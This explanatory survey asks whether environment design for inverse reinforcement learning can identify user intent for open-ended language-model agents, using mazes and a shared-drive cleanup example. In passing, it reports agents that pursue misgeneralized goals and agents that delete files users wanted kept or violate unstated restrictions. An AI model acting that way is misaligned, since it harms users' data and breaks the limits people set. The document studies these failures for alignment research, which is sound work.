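# Whether environment design for reward identification can scale to open-ended language-model agents

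## What reward identification is and why one environment is not enough

Environment design for reward identification is a machine-learning method for finding out what a person wants by choosing the situations in which to watch them act or ask for their judgement. Researchers have mostly tried it in mazes and simple control problems, where they can list the possible goals and layouts. Language-model agents use tools such as a browser, files or code to carry out tasks over many steps. They are a harder case because nobody can list in advance everything a user might want from one, or every situation it might meet.

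The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or outcome, representing how much someone wants it. The *environment* consists of the possible states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later reward counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after t steps counts as 0.9^t.

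Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from *demonstrations*, records of a person doing the task as they want it done, and infers a reward function that would explain them. This is useful because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it as a formula. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to control theory in 1964 and to economists of the 1970s who tried to recover people's utilities from their choices.

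### A maze with three goals

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) illustrates the problem with a maze that has three goal squares worth 1 each, strips of lava worth −1, and a discount factor of 0.9. The learning program sees the walls and the demonstrator's route but not the rewards. If the nearest goal is five steps away and the next is ten, they are worth about 0.59 and 0.35 at the start, so a sensible demonstrator always walks to the nearer one. More demonstrations from the same start would add nothing, because they would all end on that square. They fit a person who values all three goals just as well as one who values only the nearest.

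The program chose a new wall layout after each pair of demonstrations, keeping the goals and the lava in place. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava, whereas it found only the nearest goal when the maze stayed the same.

Even perfect data from a single environment can leave part of the reward function undetermined. Cao and colleagues study a demonstrator who favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, so an observer can learn how strongly the demonstrator prefers each action to the others. Their reward function has one number for each pair of state and action, which makes nk unknowns for n states and k actions. The probabilities of the actions in any state must add up to one, so a complete record of the demonstrator's policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n unknowns free. In a maze of 25 squares with four possible moves in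 each, the observer has 75 independent numbers to determine 100 unknowns.

Behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state unknown, the total reward the person expects to collect from that state on. Someone may step left because the left square is pleasant in itself or because it leads to something pleasant later, and both explanations predict the same behaviour in that environment. A second environment with sufficiently different transitions adds equations about the same unknown rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then determined up to an additive constant.

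### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

That leftover constant is harmless, for a reason that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make precise. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both in every environment with the same states. Multiplying a reward function R by a positive number α and adding a constant c to every state gives such an equivalent, αR + c. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same wants in different units, much as dollars and cents describe the same price. The constant drops out because it adds the same total to every policy, at least in a process that runs on for ever, as theirs does. (In a task that stops at the goal, a bonus for every step would make dawdling pay.)

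Amin and Singh call this *representational* ambiguity and advise ignoring it. They also include constant reward functions in this category. No experiment can rule these out, because a person who is indifferent to everything might do anything, including exactly what the demonstrator did. Amin and Singh therefore ask an algorithm to identify the reward function only of people who care about something.

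*Experimental* ambiguity, by contrast, comes from the choice of environment, so other environments can remove it. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Observing the agent in a rearranged grid shows that y does have a reward. In a further arrangement, the agent chooses y over x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent chooses y at exactly those distances, the observer can go beyond ranking the two rewards and infer that y is worth more than 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent, of x.

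How precisely a reward function must be identified depends on how it will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. For a robot that will only ever walk the original maze, identifying the nearest goal is enough. *Reward identification* therefore means narrowing the possible reward functions to those that would lead to the same behaviour in every environment that matters, which becomes harder as the agent has to work in a wider range of environments.

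All these inferences also rest on an assumption about how people act on what they want. The maze program treats the demonstrator's route as near-optimal. If the person had overlooked a goal or was following a habit, the program would wrongly infer a preference from the oversight or habit. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of such errors. Adding environments does not fix this by itself, because the program interprets each new demonstration using the same faulty model.

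### The same gap in trained agents

A trained agent's goal can be ambiguous in a similar way to a person's, even when the designer knows the reward function. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) draw this comparison with Amin and Singh's work in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training as well as the intended one.

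*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines two objectives as ambiguous on a set of training situations if they have the same optimal policies in all of them. An agent that competently pursues the wrong objective is then also optimal in training, so a training process that selects only for performance may produce it.

An agent can pass training with a substitute goal even if that goal conflicts with the true one on some levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a training level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal does badly on the true one. Suppose a fraction α of the levels are distinguishing, and the total reward in any level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the substitute goal on every level then scores at most α below the best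 possible average. If training stops once an agent is within ε of that best average, this agent meets the stopping condition whenever α is no larger than ε.

That result shows what is possible, and in practice a few distinguishing levels can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, however, it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

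The effect does not require reinforcement learning either. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten worked examples. In each, the model asks a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. The examples fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first". When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering.

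Which of the compatible goals an agent learns is hard to predict, but not purely random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular colours and shapes, some in one stage and most in two, and then let each choose between pairs of objects in 276 test environments. A single score per object predicted which object agents chose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. But such patterns evidently do not always carry over to other set-ups. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape.

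### Two questions, not one

An observer might want to know what the user wants or what goal the trained agent has acquired, and evidence about one does not settle the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume a reliable reward signal in the distinguishing levels, so they in effect take the user's wishes as known and ask only whether the agent will learn them. Kleine Buening and colleagues mainly try to recover the demonstrator's rewards, and they train an agent on the estimated rewards to test the estimate.

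*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to a language model's outputs to infer the model's objective. It also starts from the problem that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that an observer may be unsure of an agent's beliefs about its environment as well as its rewards, so more than one prediction of the agent's behaviour remains possible once the environment changes.

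### Cleaning up a shared drive

Suppose a user tells an agent with access to the company's files to "clean up the shared drive". The user might want to free storage, in which case the agent should look for the largest files the company can spare. They might instead want it to delete outdated files of any size, remove only duplicates, or reorganise the folders without deleting anything. Each of these is a *candidate intent*, a possible account of what the user wants, and each corresponds to a reward function over the possible final states of the drive. The files, folders, permissions and backups make up the environment.

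Suppose the only clutter on the drive is a folder of bulky old reports, each an exact copy of a file in the company's separate archive. If a user deletes that folder, the demonstration rules out the fourth intent but fits the other three, much as a walk to the nearest goal leaves other explanations open. Distinguishing those three requires a different drive, such as one with an old report that exists nowhere else.

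Agents do make this kind of mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and attributed 76 of them to the agent pursuing the wrong goal, for example by deleting files the user had asked it to archive or rename. Public reports are not a measure of how often this happens, and a request to archive files is hardly ambiguous, so better knowledge of the user's intent would not have prevented every case. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) is closer to the shared-drive example. It describes agents clearing whole areas in response to instructions, such as "clean up before pushing", that did not specify what to keep.

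In a controlled comparison, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's context and tools) on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in six versions with something vague or missing. When the goal was unclear, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often than with full instructions, partly because some stopped to ask and the test gave no reply. When the restrictions were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended restrictions fell by 73.0 points. So if a user wants nothing deleted but doesn't say so, an agent may finish the job and delete something along the way.

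Even if we knew what the user intended, we wouldn't know what goal the agent had learned. Suppose the user wants duplicate files removed, and the developers train the agent on drives where every duplicate has "copy" in its name. The agent may learn to delete any file with "copy" in its name, and it would seem to work correctly until it deleted the only version of a document called "advertising copy".

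### What scaling would require

The method would carry over from the maze to the drive only if four conditions held. First, the candidate intents would have to include the true one, or one close enough to call for the same actions, because evidence can't identify an intent that nobody has proposed. Second, someone would have to find *discriminating scenarios*, which are situations where at least two candidates call for different actions. Third, people would have to be able to respond to those scenarios without spending more effort than the responses are worth. Fourth, the agent would have to act on the result, including on drives unlike any in its training.

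Three obstacles make this hard to scale to open-ended agents. Nobody can list every possible intent behind an open-ended request, which is the *enumeration problem*; the four above leave out a user who wants the drive to look tidy before an audit. The space of environments is vast, since every arrangement of files, permissions and colleagues' habits makes a different one. Demonstrations also take a lot of human effort. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat them as scarce even in a maze, where a walk takes a few moves, and cleaning a real shared drive by hand could take someone an afternoon.

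## How to choose environments when rewards and environments can be listed

When demonstrations are scarce, each one should take place where it will reveal the most. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for the environment in which acting on present beliefs would lose the most reward. They start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible reward function. The program chooses an environment, observes the expert there and updates the prior to a *posterior*, which it uses to choose the next environment. This repeats until the allotted demonstrations run out.

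The update models the expert as taking action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c·Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking that action and acting optimally from then on, and c measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. The program scores a candidate reward function by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of each demonstrated move under that candidate. Even a small maze allows too many reward functions to score them all, so the program draws a random sample in which more probable candidates appear more often.

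### Expected loss as a guide

Let T be an environment, π a policy and R a candidate reward function. Vmax(R, T) is the largest total reward anyone could expect in T if R were the true reward function, and V(π, R, T) is the total that π would collect. The loss from following π is then

ℓ(R, T, π) = Vmax(R, T) − V(π, R, T).

Nobody knows which R is true, so Kleine Buening and colleagues average the loss over the posterior. This average is the *Bayesian regret* of π in T, or BR(T, π). For the next demonstration, the program picks the environment that solves

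max over T of [ min over π of BR(T, π) ].

The inner part finds the policy with the lowest expected loss in a given environment, which is the best anyone could do there without learning more. The outer part picks the environment where this lowest expected loss is highest.

Suppose two candidates remain, each with probability ½. Under the first, only goal A is worth 1, and under the second, goals A and B are both worth 1. The walk ends when the person reaches either goal, and the discount factor is 0.9.

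| Layout | Steps to A | Steps to B | Expected loss from walking to A | Expected loss from walking to B | Regret of the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Wall in front of A | 12 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Both goals blocked | – | – | – | – | 0 |

In the original maze, walking to A is right under both candidates, so a demonstration there would not distinguish them. With a wall in front of A, walking to A loses 0.31 if B is also a goal, and walking to B loses 0.28 if it is not. The program therefore picks this second layout. With c = 10, and treating the whole route as a single choice, the expert walks to B with a probability of about 0.96 under the second candidate and 0.06 under the first. Observing that walk raises the second candidate's probability from 50 to about 94 per cent.

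The formula also provides a stopping rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the largest regret is zero, a policy that is optimal for the average of the remaining candidates is optimal in every available environment. This holds because total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that is optimal for the average candidate also has the lowest expected loss. If that loss is zero, the policy must be optimal under every candidate that still has some probability.

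### Why not simply reduce uncertainty?

A program could instead choose whatever would most reduce its uncertainty about the rewards, but some rewards don't affect what anyone should do. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food for a person and can take only four steps. It can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn all the rewards equally well would ask about all four.

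Regret has the same advantage, because a reward that affects no sensible policy adds nothing to the expected loss. Regret also steers the program away from unsolvable environments. If walls block every goal, all policies do equally badly, so the regret is zero, as in the last row of the table.

Unsolvable environments can be informative, though, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), a successor that shares two authors with the original work. Its program chose from 100 random mazes and often picked ones with every goal blocked. The simulated expert moves at random when all moves are equally good, so its wandering showed that none of the squares it could reach was better than the others. That inference depends on knowing how the expert behaves when no move is better than another. A person who couldn't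 reach any goal might stop, or walk back and forth out of habit.

### When there is no posterior to sample

ED-BIRL (environment design with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning), the version with a posterior, suits problems with few enough states to list in a table. For larger or continuous problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues use *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL). AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a classifier to tell the imitations from the demonstrations, then extracts a reward function from the classifier. It gives a single best estimate of the reward function, without probabilities.

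The approximate version, ED-AIRL, replaces the posterior with an ensemble. After k rounds it has k separate reward estimates, each from the demonstrations in one environment, and a joint estimate from all of them. It weights the separate estimates equally and picks the environment in which a policy trained on the joint estimate loses the most, on average, compared with policies trained on the separate ones.

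The regret now measures disagreement among a few estimates, which is a weaker guide than a posterior. If every estimate contains the same mistake, they agree and the regret is low. In the second round the ensemble has only one member, so the program has almost no information for choosing an environment.

### Chosen environments against random ones

Three chosen layouts revealed every goal in the small maze, but three with randomly scattered obstacles did not. In some random layouts the expert could not reach any goal, and in the others the nearest goal usually stayed the same. On a second maze, even eight random layouts did not reveal all three goals, although Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the area around the start clear of obstacles. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, chosen environments also gave lower losses than random ones in every round.

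The continuous-control experiments were a harder test. One used a maze in which the agent moves freely and collects targets, and the others used simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with changes to gravity or to the body. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The methods that used several environments spread these demonstrations over ten environments in the maze and five in the other tasks, always starting with the unmodified one. For each learned reward function, the researchers then trained a new policy in each test environment and scored it with the true rewards, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

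| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments (ED-AIRL) | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 | −86 ± 5 |
| Random environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 |
| One environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 | −97 ± 5 |
| Imitation without a reward function (GAIL) | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 75 ± 4 |

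The evidence for using several environments is stronger than the evidence for choosing them carefully. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did much better than a single one and slightly better than chosen ones. Chosen environments did better than random ones in the maze and on Swimmer, but none of the gaps between chosen and random, on any task, is larger than about one and a half standard errors. The maze comparison also included an environment where the agent could not move, which ED-AIRL consistently avoided but random choice sometimes wasted demonstrations on.

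The continuous maze shows how a reward function learned from a single environment can be wrong. The targets could be collected in any order, but the expert happened to take the right one first, then the middle, then the left. AIRL learned from one environment a reward function that favoured this order, so an agent would lose reward for collecting the left target if the right one was blocked. ED-AIRL's reward function did not have this flaw. More demonstrations in the same environment did not help AIRL much, whereas ED-AIRL improved until it levelled off at about 65 per cent of expert performance with 25 demonstrations.

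On Swimmer, behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, scored 130 and beat every method that learned rewards, apparently because the same stroke worked in all the altered conditions. On Ant, the methods based on AIRL did worse than a random policy. AIRL was already known to fail on Ant, and a better choice of environments did not fix this.

All the demonstrators were simulated. In the small mazes, a program that followed the assumed model of choice supplied the routes. In the control tasks, the experts were policies trained on the true rewards. The experiments therefore test whether the method can recover a reward function when its assumptions about the expert are roughly true, but not how well it would work with human demonstrators.

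### Tests with people

Some related methods have involved people, though not as demonstrators. These methods grew out of work on helping designers write reward functions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer chooses between a few reward functions that the program selects. The paper's example is a flight-booking assistant whose designer, Alice, has penalised price and stopovers but forgotten overnight flights. She doesn't notice because the assistant still picks the right flight from the training list. The program then offers her two reward functions, one of which would choose a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Her answer reveals a preference that couldn't be inferred from her favourite flight in the training list. The environment stays the same. The experiments used a list of a million possible reward functions and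 simulated the designer's answers.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) changes the environment instead. A designer writes a reward function for a self-driving car in a few road scenes, and the program treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. The program then proposes the scene it predicts will be most informative, and the designer revises the reward function. Fourteen robotics experts tried this. Their cars committed fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than when scenes were chosen at random or for having the most nearby cars and obstacles. The experts came from the authors' institution and could write reward functions, which few users of an agent could do.

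Comparing two outcomes requires less of people. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples reward functions from the current beliefs, works out the best route for each, and looks for the environment and pair of routes whose comparison would be most informative. In a study, 25 people made six comparisons for each method in each of two tasks. For a robot carrying coffee across a table, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 with *CRED* and 0.75 with random environments. For a delivery robot, it was 0.78 with *CRED* and 0.57 with random environments. People also found *CRED*'s comparisons easier.

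These results are encouraging but limited. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study tested whether people could convey an assigned goal, not whether the method could discover their own preferences. The version with random environments also generated its routes at random, so the effects of environments and routes are hard to separate. In simulations that kept the route-generation method the same, choosing environments still beat drawing them at random. The difference in accuracy on the coffee task was not statistically significant.

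### The cost of looking ahead

ED-AIRL computes an environment's regret by training one policy on the joint estimate and another on each separate estimate. With 20 environments and 5 rounds, the first environment is given, and the four later choices need 2, 3, 4 and 5 training runs per environment. The total is 280 runs, not counting those needed to learn the rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of environments times the square of the number of rounds, which here is 20 × 5² = 500, the same order of magnitude. In the MuJoCo tasks, they reduced the computation by considering only five randomly drawn environments at each choice. A run still took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

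These were small networks controlling simple bodies. If each run instead trained a language-model agent for a day, 280 runs would take more than nine months one after another. Running them in parallel would take less time but wouldn't reduce the computing bill. The runs would identify only one person's reward function for one task, such as cleaning up a shared drive, so a developer could justify the expense only if many users wanted the same thing.

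Villin and colleagues avoid much of the extra computation by reusing policies that their program has already trained to learn the rewards. The program chooses the environment with the greatest *information gain*, meaning how strongly the expert's best policy there would change if the reward function changed in ways that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Uncertainty about rewards that never affect behaviour does not increase information gain, so the objection to plain uncertainty does not apply.

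Information gain also worked better in their tests, which measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. When the differences among the ten training environments varied widely in size, the loss (multiplied by 100) was 12.6 with information gain, 16.5 with the regret method and 19.6 when the program took each environment in turn. When the differences were similar in size, the figures were 2.9, 3.3 and 3.2, so careful choice made little difference. The best-performing version skips an opening phase that their proofs require. The program still needs an optimal policy for every environment in the set, which is manageable with 49 maze squares and a simulated expert.

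Other recent methods work at a similarly small scale. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses information gain to select full demonstrations in grid worlds, also with simulated demonstrators. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues) proposes a way to generate informative environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses environments first and then feedback within them that takes little effort to give, but it assumes a teacher who already knows the reward function.

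Instead of training a language-model agent on each candidate intent, a developer could describe the intent to an existing model in words and let it attempt the task. This would replace hundreds of training runs with hundreds of attempts, which take less compute, but the estimate of regret would be less reliable. If the model deletes duplicates well but reorganises folders badly, an environment may appear to separate those two intents when it only exposes a weakness in the model.

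### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

The procedure does not test whether the true reward function is among the candidates. If it is missing, as the wish for a tidy drive before an audit might be, the posterior will favour the listed intent that best fits the demonstrations. The regret can then fall to zero, and the search can end with high confidence in the wrong reward function. The proof about zero regret does not rule this out, because it covers only candidates with nonzero probability.

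The method also assumes that a reward learned in one environment means the same thing in the next. This holds in the maze, where the walls move but the squares keep their rewards. Two shared drives contain different files, so a reward for keeping a particular report on one drive has no meaning on the other. Villin et al. and Tung et al. both write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of a route or the kinds of ground it crosses. For the drives, someone would have to name features like a file's age, its size and whether a copy exists. Leaving out a feature that matters to the user would bring back the problem of the missing candidate. The user's wishes may also depend on the situation. For example, they might delete old reports from a full drive but keep them on a half-empty one.

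A near-optimal demonstrator is also harder to find for a shared drive than for a maze, because nobody cleans up thousands of files without overlooking some. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by combining several imperfect demonstrators. The method sets an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal and keeps only the reward functions consistent with all the limits. The paper tests it in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model. But someone still has to know the limits, and the method does not choose environments.

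Finally, the available environments have to cover what the agent will meet later. According to He and Dragan, their method works best when the development set includes every scenario that could arise in use. Villin and colleagues prove that more demonstrations in the available environments can reduce part of the remaining error, but not the part that comes from aspects of the reward that none of those environments reveals. For example, if every practice drive has a complete backup, a user could clean up a hundred of them without showing whether they would delete the only copy of a file.

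## How many demonstrations and answers identification takes

A developer can buy more computing time, but users will give only a limited number of demonstrations and answers. Researchers have proved how many a learner needs in several versions of the problem, some much easier than others. They write O(…) for "at most some constant times" and Ω(…) for "at least some constant times". In the first results below, d is the number of states and ε is the largest error allowed in any state's reward.

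### If the learner can build any environment

Amin and Singh prove that O(log(d/ε)) environments are enough for a learner that can build any transitions and see what the person would do in every state. They scale the rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The learner first finds those two states by a knockout tournament. It pairs the states and lets the person in each state either stay or move to the other state in the pair. One environment can test all d/2 pairs at once, which halves the number of contenders. With 100 states, seven environments find the best state and another seven find the worst.

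The learner then measures every other state against these two. In each state, the person can stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. If the person takes the gamble, the state is worth at most 1 − α. The learner adjusts α to halve the range of possible values with each new environment, so seven environments narrow it to less than 0.01. It does this for all the states in parallel, so 100 states take about 21 environments in total.

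*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) removes even the dependence on d. The learner can add a known bonus or penalty to any state, and treats one reference state as worth 0. From every other state, the person can stay or go to the reference state. If they stay despite a penalty of 0.3, the state must be worth at least 0.3 to them. The rewards lie between −1 and 1, so eight demonstrations narrow each one to a range of less than 0.01, whether there are 100 states or a million. In general, O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations are enough for precision ε.

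The logarithmic count of demonstrations leaves out most of the human effort. In this construction, a single demonstration covers what the person would do from every state, so it provides one comparison per state. Eight demonstrations contain 8 × 99 = 792 choices with 100 states, and about eight million with a million states. Only precision takes little extra effort, since a tenfold improvement requires three or four more choices per state.

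The tournament would also need strange environments, such as a maze in which a person could jump between any two squares, or a shared drive in which one click could replace the whole arrangement of files with another. Amin and Singh themselves consider this much control over an environment unrealistic.

### If the choice of environments is limited

Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for a learner with a fixed set of environments. The learner tracks the volume of reward functions that still fit the person's behaviour. It works out how much of this volume the least informative response would rule out in each environment, then picks the environment where that amount is largest.

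Suppose the best plan uses n environments. The greedy rule comes within a volume v of that plan's result after at most n ln(V/v) environments, where V is the volume at the start. If v is 1 per cent of V, the logarithm is about 4.6, so the greedy rule needs at most 23 environments to come that close to the best plan with five. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an environment can't rule out more reward functions later than it would have earlier, because some have already been ruled out. But if no available environment separates two reward functions, even the best plan can't tell them apart.

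Users usually choose a deployed agent's tasks. Amin and colleagues analyse this case by counting mistakes. The agent proposes a way to do each task. If the proposal falls short of the best by more than ε, it counts as a mistake and the person gives a demonstration. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains every reward function still possible, and acts as if the reward function at the centre were the true one. After a mistake, it cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, keeps the half that fits the demonstration, and draws the smallest new ellipsoid around that half.

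Each cut shrinks the volume by at least a factor of e^(−1/(2(d + 1))), where d is now the number of unknown rewards. The volume cannot shrink forever because the cuts never remove reward functions very close to the true one. The agent therefore makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For 99 unknown rewards and an ε of 0.01, the limit is about 164,000 mistakes. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, such as a file's age and size, d is 10 and the limit falls to about 1,600, on the paper's normalised scale.

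No algorithm can guarantee fewer than Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes. To prove this, Amin and colleagues imagine an opponent who sets tasks that each depend on a single unknown reward and have two equally likely answers. The agent is wrong about half the time, and each pass through all the rewards halves the uncertainty about them. Seven passes through 99 rewards would therefore produce about 350 mistakes.

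Real users often repeat similar tasks, and they don't choose them to expose an agent's mistakes. After the first demonstration, the agent makes few mistakes on the repeats, but it also learns little more from them about what the users want, so it can still get an unfamiliar task wrong.

These limits assume that each demonstration reveals how often the person would visit every state. If chance affects the outcome, a single run gives only a sample of those visits. The agent then has to average over a batch of mistakes before each cut, which multiplies the limit by roughly 1/ε², or 10,000 when ε is 0.01. The person must also start each demonstration at the point where the agent went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach it. On a shared drive, that would mean restoring the files to how they were just before the bad deletion.

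### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues need only two environments because their demonstrator sometimes takes worse actions. Someone who always takes the better of two actions reveals which one is better, but not by how much. In their model, taking the better action 73 per cent of the time means it is better by one unit, and 88 per cent means two units.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". Each environment leaves one unknown per state, so two environments with the same d states leave 2d unknowns. Both environments must imply the same reward for each action in each state, which gives one equation per action and state. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2d − 1 of these equations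 are independent. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, there were always 35 independent equations, the number required. Two versions of a 100-square maze also passed, although they differed only in how often a move went astray.

Identification may need few environments, but it needs many observations. The proofs assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every action. To estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.01, an observer would have to see the person face that choice about 2,500 times. Cao and colleagues also warn that, for some pairs of environments, solving the equations can magnify small errors in the estimates.

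Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function when a problem includes a variable that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the wind in a maze where gusts push the walker. A person may enjoy a north wind but can't cause one, so the preference never shows in their behaviour. This ambiguity can be harmless. After observing experts in four mazes with different winds, Rolland and colleagues could train an optimal policy for a new wind pattern without having identified the reward function.

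Knowing which features determine the reward can also remove the ambiguity. In a 400-state model of a firm's investment, two environments identified the reward function only after Rolland and colleagues restricted it to a weighted sum of three known quantities, including sales.

### Counting answers in bits

For an open-ended agent, nobody can list the states, but people can describe intents in words. The number of answers then depends on how much information it takes to pick out the right description. Information theory measures this in *bits*. A yes/no answer provides one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. If candidate i has probability p_i, the *entropy* of the beliefs is

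H = sum over i of p_i × log2(1/p_i).

No series of yes/no questions can find the true candidate with fewer than H answers on average.

The four intents for cleaning up the shared drive have an entropy of 2 bits if they are equally likely, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to tell them apart. The first could be whether to delete a large, outdated report that has no copy. A user who wants to free storage or remove outdated files would say yes, and asking about a tiny outdated file would then show which of the two they want. A user who wants only duplicates removed or nothing deleted would say no, and the second question would then be about an exact duplicate.

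Suppose an intent can be any description of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, with every description equally likely. Each token carries log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so the whole description carries about 500 bits. Finding the right description would then take about 500 answers, even if each question split the remaining candidates exactly in half.

Most of those descriptions are gibberish, though, and many of the rest call for the same actions. A prior that favours sensible requests greatly reduces the number of answers needed. If the true intent has a prior probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million, 20 error-free answers are enough, provided that each question halves the remaining probability. An intent with a prior probability of 2^−60 would take 60 answers.

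People might well answer 20 questions about a task that matters to them, so the count alone does not rule the method out. Finding questions that split the probability evenly is harder. If candidate intents with 99 per cent of the probability imply the same action in a scenario, the answer provides only about 0.08 bits on average. At that rate, 20 bits would take about 250 questions. Four intents are easy to split by hand, but with a million, a person or program has to work out which action each one implies in every proposed scenario. The count also assumes that the true intent is among the candidates.

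Richer responses provide more information, but they take more effort. A choice among eight options provides at most 3 bits. A user who decides which of 1,000 files to delete provides at most 1,000 bits, but has to make 1,000 decisions.

### The cost of wrong answers

People misread questions and change their minds. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, it provides at most 1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) = e log2(1/e) + (1 − e) log2(1/(1 − e)). This gives the following approximate minimum numbers of answers:

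| Wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | Answers for a 500-bit description | Answers with a 20-bit prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 500 | 20 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.53 | 940 | 38 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.19 | 2,600 | 106 |
| 2 in 5 | 0.03 | 17,000 | 690 |

Simple methods need more answers than this. If one answer in ten is wrong, a user who answers 20 questions once each gets them all right only 12 per cent of the time. Asking each question seven times and taking the majority raises this to about 95 per cent, but takes 140 answers. Repeating questions works only if the errors are independent, and someone who misunderstands a scenario will probably misunderstand it again.

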